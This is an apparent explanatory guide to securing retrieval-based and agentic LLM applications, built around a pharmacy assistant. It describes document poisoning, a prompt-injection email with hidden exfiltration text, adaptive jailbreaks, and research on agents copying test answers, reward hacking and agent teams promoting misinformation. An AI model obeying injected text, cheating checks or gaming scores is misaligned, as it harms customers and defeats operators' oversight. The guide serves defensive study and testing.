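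This result is milder than Bloomberg's, perhaps partly because the researchers sorted the documents differently. An and colleagues called a document unsafe only if both judges did, so their "safe" group may include some paragraphs with partial answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a model confirm that none of their on-topic articles answered the question. The models also differ, and the Bloomberg effect can occur even with this stricter sorting, as it did with Qwen.

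Random articles led to the fewest unsafe answers, but in many of the refusals the model said only that the documents lacked the information. Such a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised the request as unsafe, since it might answer once the search finds a document that has the information. Testers who count refusals should also record the reason given for each one.

Neither study tested the leading models of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them such questions would break the providers' terms of service.

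### Planted false documents

The documents in these experiments were genuine, but an attacker can also plant a false one, such as a leaflet with the wrong maximum dose, so that the assistant misinforms every customer who asks. Wei Zou and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, PoisonedRAG. They reported that planting five texts per target question in a corpus of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

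A few planted texts are enough because they compete only with the handful of genuine passages on the same subject, not with the whole corpus. If the harness selects five passages and an attacker has planted five that match closely, the model may see no genuine ones. A larger corpus gives little protection unless it contains more genuine passages on that subject.

Even one document can have a large effect once it reaches the model. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave Llama-3.1-8B one article containing the answer, the share of responses that gave the specific harmful information rose from 6.4% to 41.3%. They note that such articles could stand in for a poisoned document. But they gave the article to the model directly, so the result doesn't show how often a search would find it.

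Unlike prompt injection, a planted falsehood works without giving the model any instructions. The assistant can follow every rule in its system prompt and still give a dangerous answer, because those rules require it to trust the leaflets.

Vetting helps here more than it does against harmful questions. If only the chain's pharmacists can add leaflets, an attacker has to deceive a pharmacist or break into the system. But many applications later add sources that nobody vets:

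- Customers may upload documents, such as a photographed prescription. The harness should keep each upload in that customer's session and out of the shared corpus.
- Staff may be able to edit an internal wiki. The harness can search only approved versions and record who changed what.
- An agent may save notes from conversations and retrieve them later. A customer could claim that a pharmacist has approved a double dose, and the agent could save this as a fact. The harness should store the source with each note, keep one customer's notes away from other customers, and never let a note override a leaflet.

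Write permissions and separate collections are enforced safeguards, so they work even if the model treats the false text as true. For doses, the harness can also require two approved documents from different sources to agree, though this fails if one was copied from the other. With a log of the passages behind each answer, the pharmacy can identify which customers to contact after it finds a false leaflet, although the log won't prevent an attack.

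### Choosing and testing the remedies

Filtering retrieved passages for harmful content misses most of the problem. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful act and 19% of the pages that argued against it. Even a perfect filter wouldn't prevent the unsafe answers that come from safe passages. Leaving out documents that the application doesn't need is more useful. For example, a pharmacists' toxicology handbook with detailed lethal doses belongs in a separate collection that the customer assistant can't search.

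A guard can also judge the request and the page together. This caught 86% of the harmful combinations and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones. But when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the same pages, the guard flagged only 35%. It was reacting mainly to the request, so a user who hides their purpose could get past it. The check is still useful because many people who ask dangerous questions ask them openly.

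Checking the finished answer catches harmful details that came from the model's memory. After filtering, 5.1% of responses with retrieval were still harmful, compared with 3.6% without retrieval. The filter also had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%. Every request in this test was harmful, so the rate for ordinary customers may be much lower, but the pharmacy should measure it before blocking any answers.

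The average harm score was slightly higher when a model fetched a page in response to a harmful request (2.66) than when it had fetched the page in an earlier turn (2.44) or the harness had put the text in the prompt (2.47). For a fixed set of leaflets, the harness can easily do the searching instead of the model.

Safety instructions recover some of the loss. In the Yu study, telling the agents to consider ethical and safety concerns before searching and answering raised the average refusal rate from about 60–63% to 70–75%, still below the 84% without retrieval. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examined the decision to search and found that safety warnings cut harmful calls to a page-fetching tool by an average of 14 percentage points. Even with the strongest combination, models still made the call for 6% to 72% of harmful requests. Stopping the search isn't enough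 either, since Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly from memory.

An and colleagues recommend safety training that includes retrieved text, which would address the cause they suspect. There is some indirect evidence that training can help. When Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, some of the models also became less likely to fetch pages for such requests. The effect was partial, and they ran each training only once. Operators should compare candidate models using the application's own documents. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of five models without retrieval, but the least safe when given articles that contained the answer or were on the topic.

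The best evidence on 2026 models comes from tests of complete applications. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four OpenAI models, alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific work, on 50 harmful chemistry requests. When the requests were direct, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of them alone and 72% in the worst harness. GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, did no worse in any of the harnesses than it did alone.

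The researchers then used PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request after reading the application's replies. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% inside the harnesses. Against GPT-6-Luna, the success rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. The harnesses add instructions, tools and repeated model calls as well as retrieved information, and Lee and colleagues don't know which part caused the change. One harness made GPT-5.2 more resistant to PAIR.

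PAIR did well where the Bloomberg attacks failed, probably because it adapted to the complete application instead of reusing text written for the model alone. The pharmacy should therefore test its assistant with the real leaflets, prompt and tools, using both plain harmful questions and an attacker that adapts to the replies. Running the same questions on the model alone will show whether a weakness comes from the model or the application. The pharmacy should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model or prompt, or adds a tool or a new kind of document.

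## How can an application handle documents that contain hostile instructions?

Suppose the pharmacy chain also lets its assistant process refund requests that arrive by email. When a staff member tells it to deal with a message, it reads the message, looks up the order, pays the refund and replies. Anyone can write to the pharmacy's address, and one message ends with a line in white text that tells the assistant to forward the customer's record to an outside address. If the assistant obeys this line as if the staff member had written it, the prompt injection has succeeded. An injected instruction can do more harm than a false leaflet because it can make the assistant misuse any of its tools, not just give a wrong answer.

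Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, so a document such as an email reaches it in the same stream of tokens as its instructions.

The assistant can't disregard every request in an email either, because reading requests is its job. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which could be part of a cleanup the user wants or an attempt to destroy data. They define an injection through a document as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. A filter based only on wording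 can't check either condition, so it will block some legitimate requests, miss some attacks, or both.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

The simplest defences are advisory safeguards that show the model which text is untrusted. In spotlighting, the harness puts markers around the email or encodes it, so that the model can more easily tell where the text came from. In sandwiching, the harness repeats the user's task after the email, much as it can repeat a safety rule after a user's message.

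A detector looks for injected instructions in incoming text. PromptGuard (from Meta) and PIGuard are classifiers that label text as safe or suspicious. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the data, not the user.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking. It paired user tasks with attackers' goals in 420 combinations and tried five standard attacks on each. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The last column is based on 97 tasks without an attack.

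| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |

Spotlighting made little difference. One attack, which imitates the markers of a chat format, succeeded 45.7% of the time with spotlighting and 46.2% without it. A larger model might follow the harness's markers more reliably.

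The detectors stopped more attacks, but often kept the agent from finishing the user's task. When PromptGuard flags an email, the agent loses the whole email, including the order number it needs. Against the attack that imitates a chat format, PromptGuard let through only 0.2% of injections, but the agent finished just 16% of the users' tasks, compared with 32% without a defence. An attacker who only wants to stop the pharmacy from processing refunds could exploit this.

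PromptGuard's protection was also uneven. It stopped two of the five attacks completely, but an attack that uses details of the agent's tools still succeeded 31% of the time. It didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-4B finished, but it lowered the share for another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 40% to 32%.

### Training a model to resist

OpenAI trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions by their source, but the five standard attacks still succeeded against it 47% of the time. In a more direct approach, developers have an attacker model write injections in a simulated environment and then train the agent to resist the ones that work.

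He and colleagues found that a larger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily produce a safer agent. They ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. One succeeded on 69% of the tasks and the other on 33%. They then used the same method to train a copy of the model on each tool's attacks, and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 other tasks. The most effective attack succeeded on 19 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of four such comparisons. He and colleagues think the attack tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the agent trained on thousands of examples but few kinds of attack.

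Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker model for finding new techniques. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and software builds a catalogue of techniques from these descriptions. Part of the attacker model's reward is:

reward = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 if the agent carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. The other term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the catalogue accounts for the new attack. A reworded version of an old attack therefore gets an overall score close to 0.

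The agent then learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether every planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. It can use information from a tool result to pursue that goal, but can't treat the result as authorisation for a new one.

Training of this kind can make an agent give up whenever a text looks suspicious. In one of the comparisons, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B finished from 40% to 15%. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token the agent writes in response to an attack:

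score = log [p(token, if told to ignore the injection) / p(token, if told to obey it)]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the token. A positive score means the token fits the user's task better than the attacker's. Training can then discourage only the tokens that lead to a wrong tool call.

After this training, the standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on three of the four models tested, and 2.2% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B. With no attack present, Qwen3-4B finished 63 of the 97 tasks, up from 60 before the training.

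Persistent attackers did better. He and colleagues let two attack programs make about 250 attempts at each of 40 tasks, rewriting the injection after seeing what the agent did. The programs succeeded on 0% to 10% of the tasks, depending on the model. The 10% was for GPT-OSS-20B, down from 92.5% before the training. The researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, so they are known weak spots. But 10% is only 4 tasks out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. The attack programs also relied on a small model, and He and colleagues say that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often. Adaptive testing has broken many published defences that first looked effective, as Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026)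 also describe in *PIArena*.

Even an injection success rate of 0.5% may be too high for a public email address, because an attacker can send more emails. An operator should prefer a model that resists injections, but should also limit what happens when one succeeds.

### Six designs that limit the damage

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the model will sometimes obey hostile instructions. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, the surrounding software must make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to build such an agent, each of which makes it less flexible.

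In the *action-selector* pattern, the model sees the user's request and picks from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order or opening the page for changing a password. It never sees the results of these actions, so hostile text in a database can't influence it. The user's request can still make the model pick the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for that user. The model also can't discuss what an action returned, and the application can't handle requests the developer didn't foresee.

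In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the model sets its list of tool calls from the user's request before it sees any tool results. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add another step, but it can still change what the email says. An attack in the user's own request can change the plan itself. Steps that look harmless can also cause harm in combination. For example, an assistant that may only find and move files could still move a confidential file to a public drive. This pattern doesn't suit tasks where the choice of the next step depends on the result of the last one.

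The *map-reduce* pattern is for collections of documents. A separate model call with no tools reads each document and returns an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no. Ordinary code, or an agent that sees only these answers, then combines them and decides what to do. If the task is to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, one call per file decides whether that file is an invoice. Instructions in a hostile file can cause that file to be counted as an invoice, but can't affect how the application judges the other files. The drawback is that the pattern discards any relevant information that doesn't fit the narrow format.

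Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the more general *dual LLM* pattern in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a name such as $VAR$, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the address. A hostile document therefore can't give the privileged model instructions, although it can still control what $VAR$ contains. The privileged model also can't adjust its plan in response to anything unexpected in the document.

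In *code-then-execute*, the privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request, and software then runs it. The program can call tools and use quarantined models to process untrusted text. It can also contain loops and conditions, so this pattern can handle more tasks than a simple list of steps. Untrusted data can't add branches to the program, but it can determine which branch the program takes and corrupt the values the program passes to its tools. The model also has to anticipate everything the task will require before seeing any of the data.

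The other five patterns offer limited protection against a hostile request, whether the user wrote it or unknowingly copied it from an attacker's website. *Context minimisation* addresses this by deleting the request once the model no longer needs it. The model might first turn a customer's request for a car quote into a database query. The harness then removes the request, and the model writes its reply using only the query and the results. A hidden instruction to offer a huge discount can't affect that reply, but it can still affect the query. The reply also can't take account of anything in the request that the query left out.

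In the strictest version of this pattern, the pharmacy's application uses the customer's question only to find leaflet passages, then displays those passages unchanged. Every word of the answer then comes from an approved leaflet, but a manipulative question can still make the search leave out a warning.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. They also recommend building agents for specific applications, because they think a general-purpose agent based on current models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

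### A refund to a new account

One of the emails to the pharmacy says that an 8.90-euro box of ibuprofen arrived damaged, and gives the order number. The sender writes that she has changed banks and would like the refund sent to her new account. The email also contains the white text about forwarding the customer's record. The request to use a new account doesn't look like an attack, but it may come from the customer or from someone who found her delivery slip.

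A staff member asks the assistant to process the refund and reply. With plan-then-execute, the assistant writes this plan before opening the email:

1. Read the email.
2. Look up the order it mentions.
3. Refund the order.
4. Reply to the sender.

The harness carries out these four steps and rejects any other action. The instruction to forward the customer's record fails because the plan has no step for it. But the plan fixes only the sequence of actions. The model still supplies the refund amount and account number after reading the email, so if the email is fraudulent, the assistant pays the fraudster without departing from its plan. An attacker could also revise the injection, telling the assistant to copy the customer's record into its reply.

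The developer therefore has to decide where each argument may come from:

| Argument | Source in a simple design | Safer source |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | The email | The email, with a check that the order belongs to the sender |
| Amount | The model, after reading the email | The order record |
| Account | The email | The original method of payment |
| Text of the reply | The model, after reading the email and the record | A fixed template |

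If refunds always go to the original method of payment, the refund tool doesn't need an account number. A fraudster can fake an email's sender, so the check on the order number isn't secure by itself, but they would gain nothing from a refund of 8.90 euros to the customer's own card.

In the dual LLM pattern, the quarantined model reads the same email and extracts the order number, the reason for the refund and the new account number. The white text reaches only this model, which has no tools. The harness accepts an order number only if it has the right number of digits, and a reason only if it is on a short list. The privileged model then calls the refund tool with $ORDER$ and $ACCOUNT$.

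The money still goes to the new account. The fraudster's account number is valid, so it passes any format check, and the privileged model has no access to that number, so it can't detect that it differs from the one on record. Separating instructions from data protects the choice of actions, but to protect the payment, the harness must also track where the account number came from.

### Tracking where each value came from

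*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a code-then-execute system from Google DeepMind. The privileged model writes its program in a restricted version of Python, and the software that runs the program tags every value with the sources it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short piece of code called a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call.

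In the pharmacy's case, the account number gets a tag marking it as from an email. The number keeps the tag if the program reformats it or copies it into another variable. A policy for the refund tool can then block any payment to an account whose number came from an email. Another policy can use the tags on the customer's record to stop the assistant from sending the record to anyone but the customer.

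The first policy also blocks a genuine customer who has changed banks. The harness could reply with a link to the pharmacy's website, where she can log in and enter the new number. The number would then come from an authenticated customer instead of an email, and the policy could allow the payment.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides a mathematical basis for such policies. It describes agents like CaMeL in a small formal language and shows that changing data labelled as untrusted can't change any value that tests as trusted. This guarantee depends on the labels being correct. If a developer marks a database as trusted but customers can edit part of it, an attacker can put a false account number there.

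He and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with the same five attacks. CaMeL cut the attacks' average success rate from 33.3% to 1.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 1.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. These were the lowest rates among the defences that don't retrain the model. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may have only needed to change an argument of a tool call the program already included.

CaMeL also made the agents somewhat less useful. Qwen3-4B finished 37.1% of user tasks under attack, down from 44.5%, and 57.7% without an attack, down from 61.9%. Llama-3.1-8B finished 28.0% under attack, down from 33.1%, but its share hardly changed without one. Both models are small, and a more capable model would probably write better programs.

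The models trained with PIPETTE did better than CaMeL on both security and usefulness, except that Llama-3.1-8B finished the same share of tasks with either defence when there was no attack. These results don't show that training can replace CaMeL, because the averages come from attacks that don't adapt. Adaptive attackers still sometimes succeeded against the trained models, and He and colleagues didn't run those attackers against CaMeL. A CaMeL policy that blocks payments to accounts named in emails doesn't depend on whether the model recognises an attack, so a cleverer email wouldn't get past it. CaMeL can also use a trained model, which would combine the two defences.

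### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens. If the assistant has already searched the customer's orders and written a reply when a policy blocks the payment, it has wasted this work. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every path that the program could take and tests each rule on all of them. One of its sample rules fits the refund case:

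AG (send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted))

A means "on every path" and G means "at every step". The rule forbids any payment in which the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. If a path breaks the rule, the checking software returns it, and the model uses it to repair the program. For the refund email, the repaired program might take the account from the order record.

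These rules can also cover the order and completion of steps, which are difficult to express as checks on single tool calls. For example, the pharmacy could require every refund request to end in a payment or a handover to staff. But CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. It also can't check facts known only when the program runs, such as who may read a particular record, so CaMeL's own checks are still necessary.

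### When one agent calls another

Many applications divide work between several agents. The pharmacy might have one agent that searches its database, another that sends messages, and a coordinator that gives them tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a system can be vulnerable even if CaMeL protects every agent in it.

A coordinator agent was told to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator correctly handled this entry as data that their planning models couldn't see. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the message agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, the message agent's planning model read the hostile instruction and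 added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, in which agents send each other trusted instructions and untrusted data separately. An agent's planning model receives only the instructions. The data keeps its tags as it moves between agents, so policies about its source still work.

The researchers tested five language models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% of the time with multi-CaMeL. Protecting the agents separately was nearly sufficient against these attacks, but an attacker who knows about the gap between agents could target it. Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. None of these tests used policies on the values passed to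 tools. They only measured whether an attacker could change which actions the agents took, so the pharmacy would still need its rule about account numbers.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

CaMeL takes a lot of work to set up. Every application can use a simpler measure, least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The agent that handles refund emails needs one customer's order, but its database login may open every customer's records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The harness should therefore limit each session to one customer's records.

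Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent should never have more access than its user, and should have less where possible. This applies to what the agent reads as well as what it does. A booking assistant that looks for free times in a calendar doesn't need to see event descriptions, where an outsider could have hidden an instruction. Tools should be limited too. The standard command for finding files on many computers can also run programs on them, so an agent should get a tool that can only search.

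An agent that writes and runs its own code needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. A checklist in a blog post by Willison (2026) recommends running unattended coding agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating system's sandbox. It also recommends restricting their network access and keeping passwords and access keys out of their reach. The same post describes an attack that exploited the agent's environment without the model ever obeying a hostile instruction. A detector for injected instructions could miss such an attack, but a sandbox can limit the damage.

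A sandbox doesn't control what the agent writes in its answer. A hostile email could make the agent include an image whose web address contains part of a customer's record. When someone opens the answer, their browser sends that information to the attacker's server by requesting the image. The harness can prevent this by removing images and links that point to unapproved addresses.

### The Rule of Two

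It is often hard to tell whether an application has too much access, because each permission looks reasonable in isolation. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
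- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An injected instruction can cause an agent to leak data only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive data and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak. If a task requires all three, Meta advises supervising the agent, for example by having a person approve its actions.

The pharmacy's refund agent has all three properties, since it reads emails from strangers, sees customers' orders and pays out money. The pharmacy can remove one of them in several ways. It could accept refund requests only through a form with fixed fields, so that no free text reaches the agent. It could keep customers' records away from the agent that reads emails, but that agent could then only sort the requests, not decide on them. Or it could have staff approve the refunds that the agent prepares.

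An agent's permissions can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with access to the internet but not to private data. It can later get access to internal systems if the harness first permanently disables its outside communication. The agent may still have a hostile instruction in its context window, but it can no longer send anything out.

The rule is a rough guide, and an agent that satisfies it can still do harm. An agent that reads web pages and posts on the pharmacy's social media account could publish something offensive even if it has no access to private data. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer, and that a person may approve a harmful action without reading it properly.

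The rule also lets developers use judgement about what counts as removing a property. In Meta's example, an email agent satisfies the rule if it can send new messages only to trusted recipients, even though it still communicates with the outside world. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy could let its agent automatically make small refunds to the original payment method, and require staff approval only for refunds to a new account.

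## Does working in a loop make a model safer or riskier?

Most designs that protect an agent from hostile emails limit how freely it can react to what it reads. This makes the loop less useful, because an agent that reacts to results can look up a fact instead of guessing, test its work, and correct a mistake before anyone sees it. But each extra step is another chance to break a rule, and an agent can make mistakes in what it does as well as what it says.

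### Reasoning between actions

In the usual loop, the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced this pattern in 2022 as ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Suppose a customer complains to the pharmacy that her refund hasn't arrived. The model writes that it should check whether the payment went out, then calls the payment tool. The result shows the bank rejected the payment because her card had expired. The model reasons that a second payment to the same card would fail too, and hands the case to staff. Without the lookup, it would have had to guess why the refund hadn't arrived.

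The model's reasoning stays in the context window, so it affects the next action. It can also make the model more likely to detect that a task is harmful. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for agents, such as ordering a forged passport, with harmless imitation tools. Asking the agent to describe its planned tool calls and how they fit together raised the refusal rate from 48.9% to 61.7% for GPT-4o and from 85.2% to 93.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simply telling GPT-4o to think step by step made almost no difference.

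An instruction to refuse malicious requests worked better than asking for a plan, raising GPT-4o's refusal rate to 82.6%. Once the researchers added a jailbreak, GPT-4o refused about 13% of the tasks whether or not it was asked for a plan.

### A second opinion from the same model

In self-critique, the model writes a draft, reviews it and writes a new version. The pharmacy's harness could prompt the assistant to check each answer about medicines for errors before sending it.

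*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In one version, the model reviewed its own answers and decided whether to change them. In the other, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the model as soon as it was right, so it revised only wrong answers. The table shows the share of correct answers.

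| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of its own review | When it revised only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The models could often fix an answer when they knew it was wrong, but they were bad at judging whether it was wrong. A request to look for problems led them to change correct answers too. (The last column flatters the method on multiple-choice questions, since learning that one option is wrong makes even a guess among the others more likely to succeed.)

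Some apparent gains from self-critique came from a poor first prompt. An earlier study reported that self-critique raised the score on a writing task with set requirements from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly in the original prompt and scored 81.8% without self-critique. Adding self-critique lowered the score to 75.1%. If the pharmacy's review prompt requires a unit for every dose, the system prompt should probably require it too.

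These models are old, and the paper's title is now too strong. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, corrected such errors without outside help. Silver and colleagues suggest that the training behind recent reasoning models strengthens an ability models already had.

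However, correcting a slip partway through an answer is different from reviewing a finished one. A review improves accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Suppose the assistant gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. A review that fixes half of the 50 wrong answers but spoils 3% of the right ones fixes 25 and spoils about 28. The more accurate the model is to begin with, the smaller the share of right answers a review can spoil and still help.

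### Feedback from outside

A failing test or an error from the refund tool gives the model information it didn't have when it wrote the draft. That information is a better reason to change an answer than a general request to look again, but the model still has to act on it.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes agents that had to answer questions whose answers were missing from the documents they could search. With an ordinary search tool, the agents often made up an answer, and 65% of these answers copied text from an irrelevant passage. The researchers changed the tool so that it refused such searches and explained why. Averaged across Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of these questions that the agents declined rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. A prompt instruction alone raised it to 32.3%.

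The tool's refusal had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They declined 1.4% of the questions with the ordinary tool and 3.2% with the new one, while the prompt instruction raised the rate to 17.3%. A more capable model may be more likely to answer from what it learned in training, so the pharmacy can't assume that a better model will follow its tools more closely. It is safer for the harness to decline when the search finds no suitable leaflet.

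Outside feedback can also be wrong, so a loop that runs until every test passes depends on the tests being correct. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, five of seven models violated the written specification to pass a faulty test.

### How small risks accumulate

The chance of at least one violation builds up over the steps of a task as it does over many customers. With probability p at each step and n independent steps, it is:

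1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% over 10 steps and 39% over 100 steps. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 steps, the failure rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

In practice, each step depends on the earlier ones, because the model reads the record of them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that when agents kept a memory from one game to the next, cheating tended to recur once it had started. The models in *History Anchors* likewise continued a series of harmful decisions when prompted to be consistent.

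When violations cluster, fewer tasks contain one. In an extreme case, an agent breaks a rule at every step in one task out of 200 and never in the other 199. Its average rate is still 0.5% per step, but only 0.5% of tasks contain a violation instead of 39%. The harm may be just as great, though, because each of those tasks contains 100 violations.

The risk per step also varies. Reading a record usually does less damage than paying out money. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found more cheating as tasks became harder, so an agent that keeps failing may be more dangerous than one making progress. A model can also follow its rules less closely as the history grows, or lose them when the harness summarises it. But risk can also fall during a session. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Llama-3.1-8B was much safer after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start.

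The pharmacy should therefore run complete tasks of realistic length and count how many contain a violation, rather than extrapolate from the violation rate for single steps. Because violations tend to recur, the harness should also stop an agent after the first one it detects. The agent shouldn't resume with the same history, because that history contains an example of breaking the rule.

### Improving a score at other people's expense

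Reward hacking means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The term usually refers to training, where a model learns whatever behaviour scores well. But a loop can also cause it after training, because the model receives a score for each attempt and adjusts the next one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a set-up in which one model repeatedly revises its work after another model grades it, and the grades can keep rising while the true quality falls.

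Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) called this in-context reward hacking. In one of their simulations, an agent revised its Twitter posts to get more engagement, and the posts also became more toxic.

Agents sometimes cheat on tests by looking up the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could read files in a folder where the software had saved earlier test results. Some found the expected answer to the current question and copied it. The researchers noticed because these agents passed a test case that an agent could pass only by cheating. Operators can include an impossible case to detect this, and should keep the answers where the agent can't access them.

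Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested what happens when a higher score harms other people. Agents had to write a program that chooses 50 news articles to maximise total views. The articles came from a collection that labels misinformation, and the researchers gave the misinformation more views on average, so an agent could score higher by recommending false stories. The agents usually discovered this only as they worked. The researchers ran each finished program on new articles and recorded the views and the share of misinformation.

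Researchers compared a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among several coding agents that approved one another's changes, giving each setup 50 attempts. On scales from 0 to 1, the teams scored 0.087 higher for views and 0.142 lower for avoiding misinformation. In 30 attempts, the single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. The team relied on a language model alone in 37 of its attempts.

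Shen and colleagues think dividing the task was part of the cause, because an agent with a narrow assignment tends to drop concerns not included in the assignment. Approval by other agents didn't reliably help. In one run, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

Teams don't always behave worse. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference almost disappeared in a hospital task about treating sepsis and in a set of business consulting tasks. In the news task, both versions recommended less misinformation than before, but the gap between them stayed the same. The GPT models showed no general difference. An operator who splits up a task should therefore test the whole team and include any rule that applies to the whole task in every agent's instructions.

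The pharmacy could create the same conflict with a single agent by asking it to reduce the cost of refunds and showing it the weekly total. The agent could then lower the total by turning away honest customers. The pharmacy should also have staff check a sample of rejected claims, and shouldn't use the weekly total as the agent's only measure of success.

### Refusing in chat but complying as an agent

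Some models are less cautious as agents from the first step. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of their agent tasks as similar chat requests that needed only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50.0% of the agent tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a larger difference for GPT-4o, which complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat and 74% as an agent controlling a web browser.

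In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. They gave AgentHarm requests to eight open-weight models, first as ordinary chat. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of them. A system prompt that described it as an agent but gave it no tools made little difference (96%). When the researchers also showed it the tools but asked for a conversational reply, it refused 40% to 55%, depending on the system prompt. When they told it to use the tools, it refused 10%.

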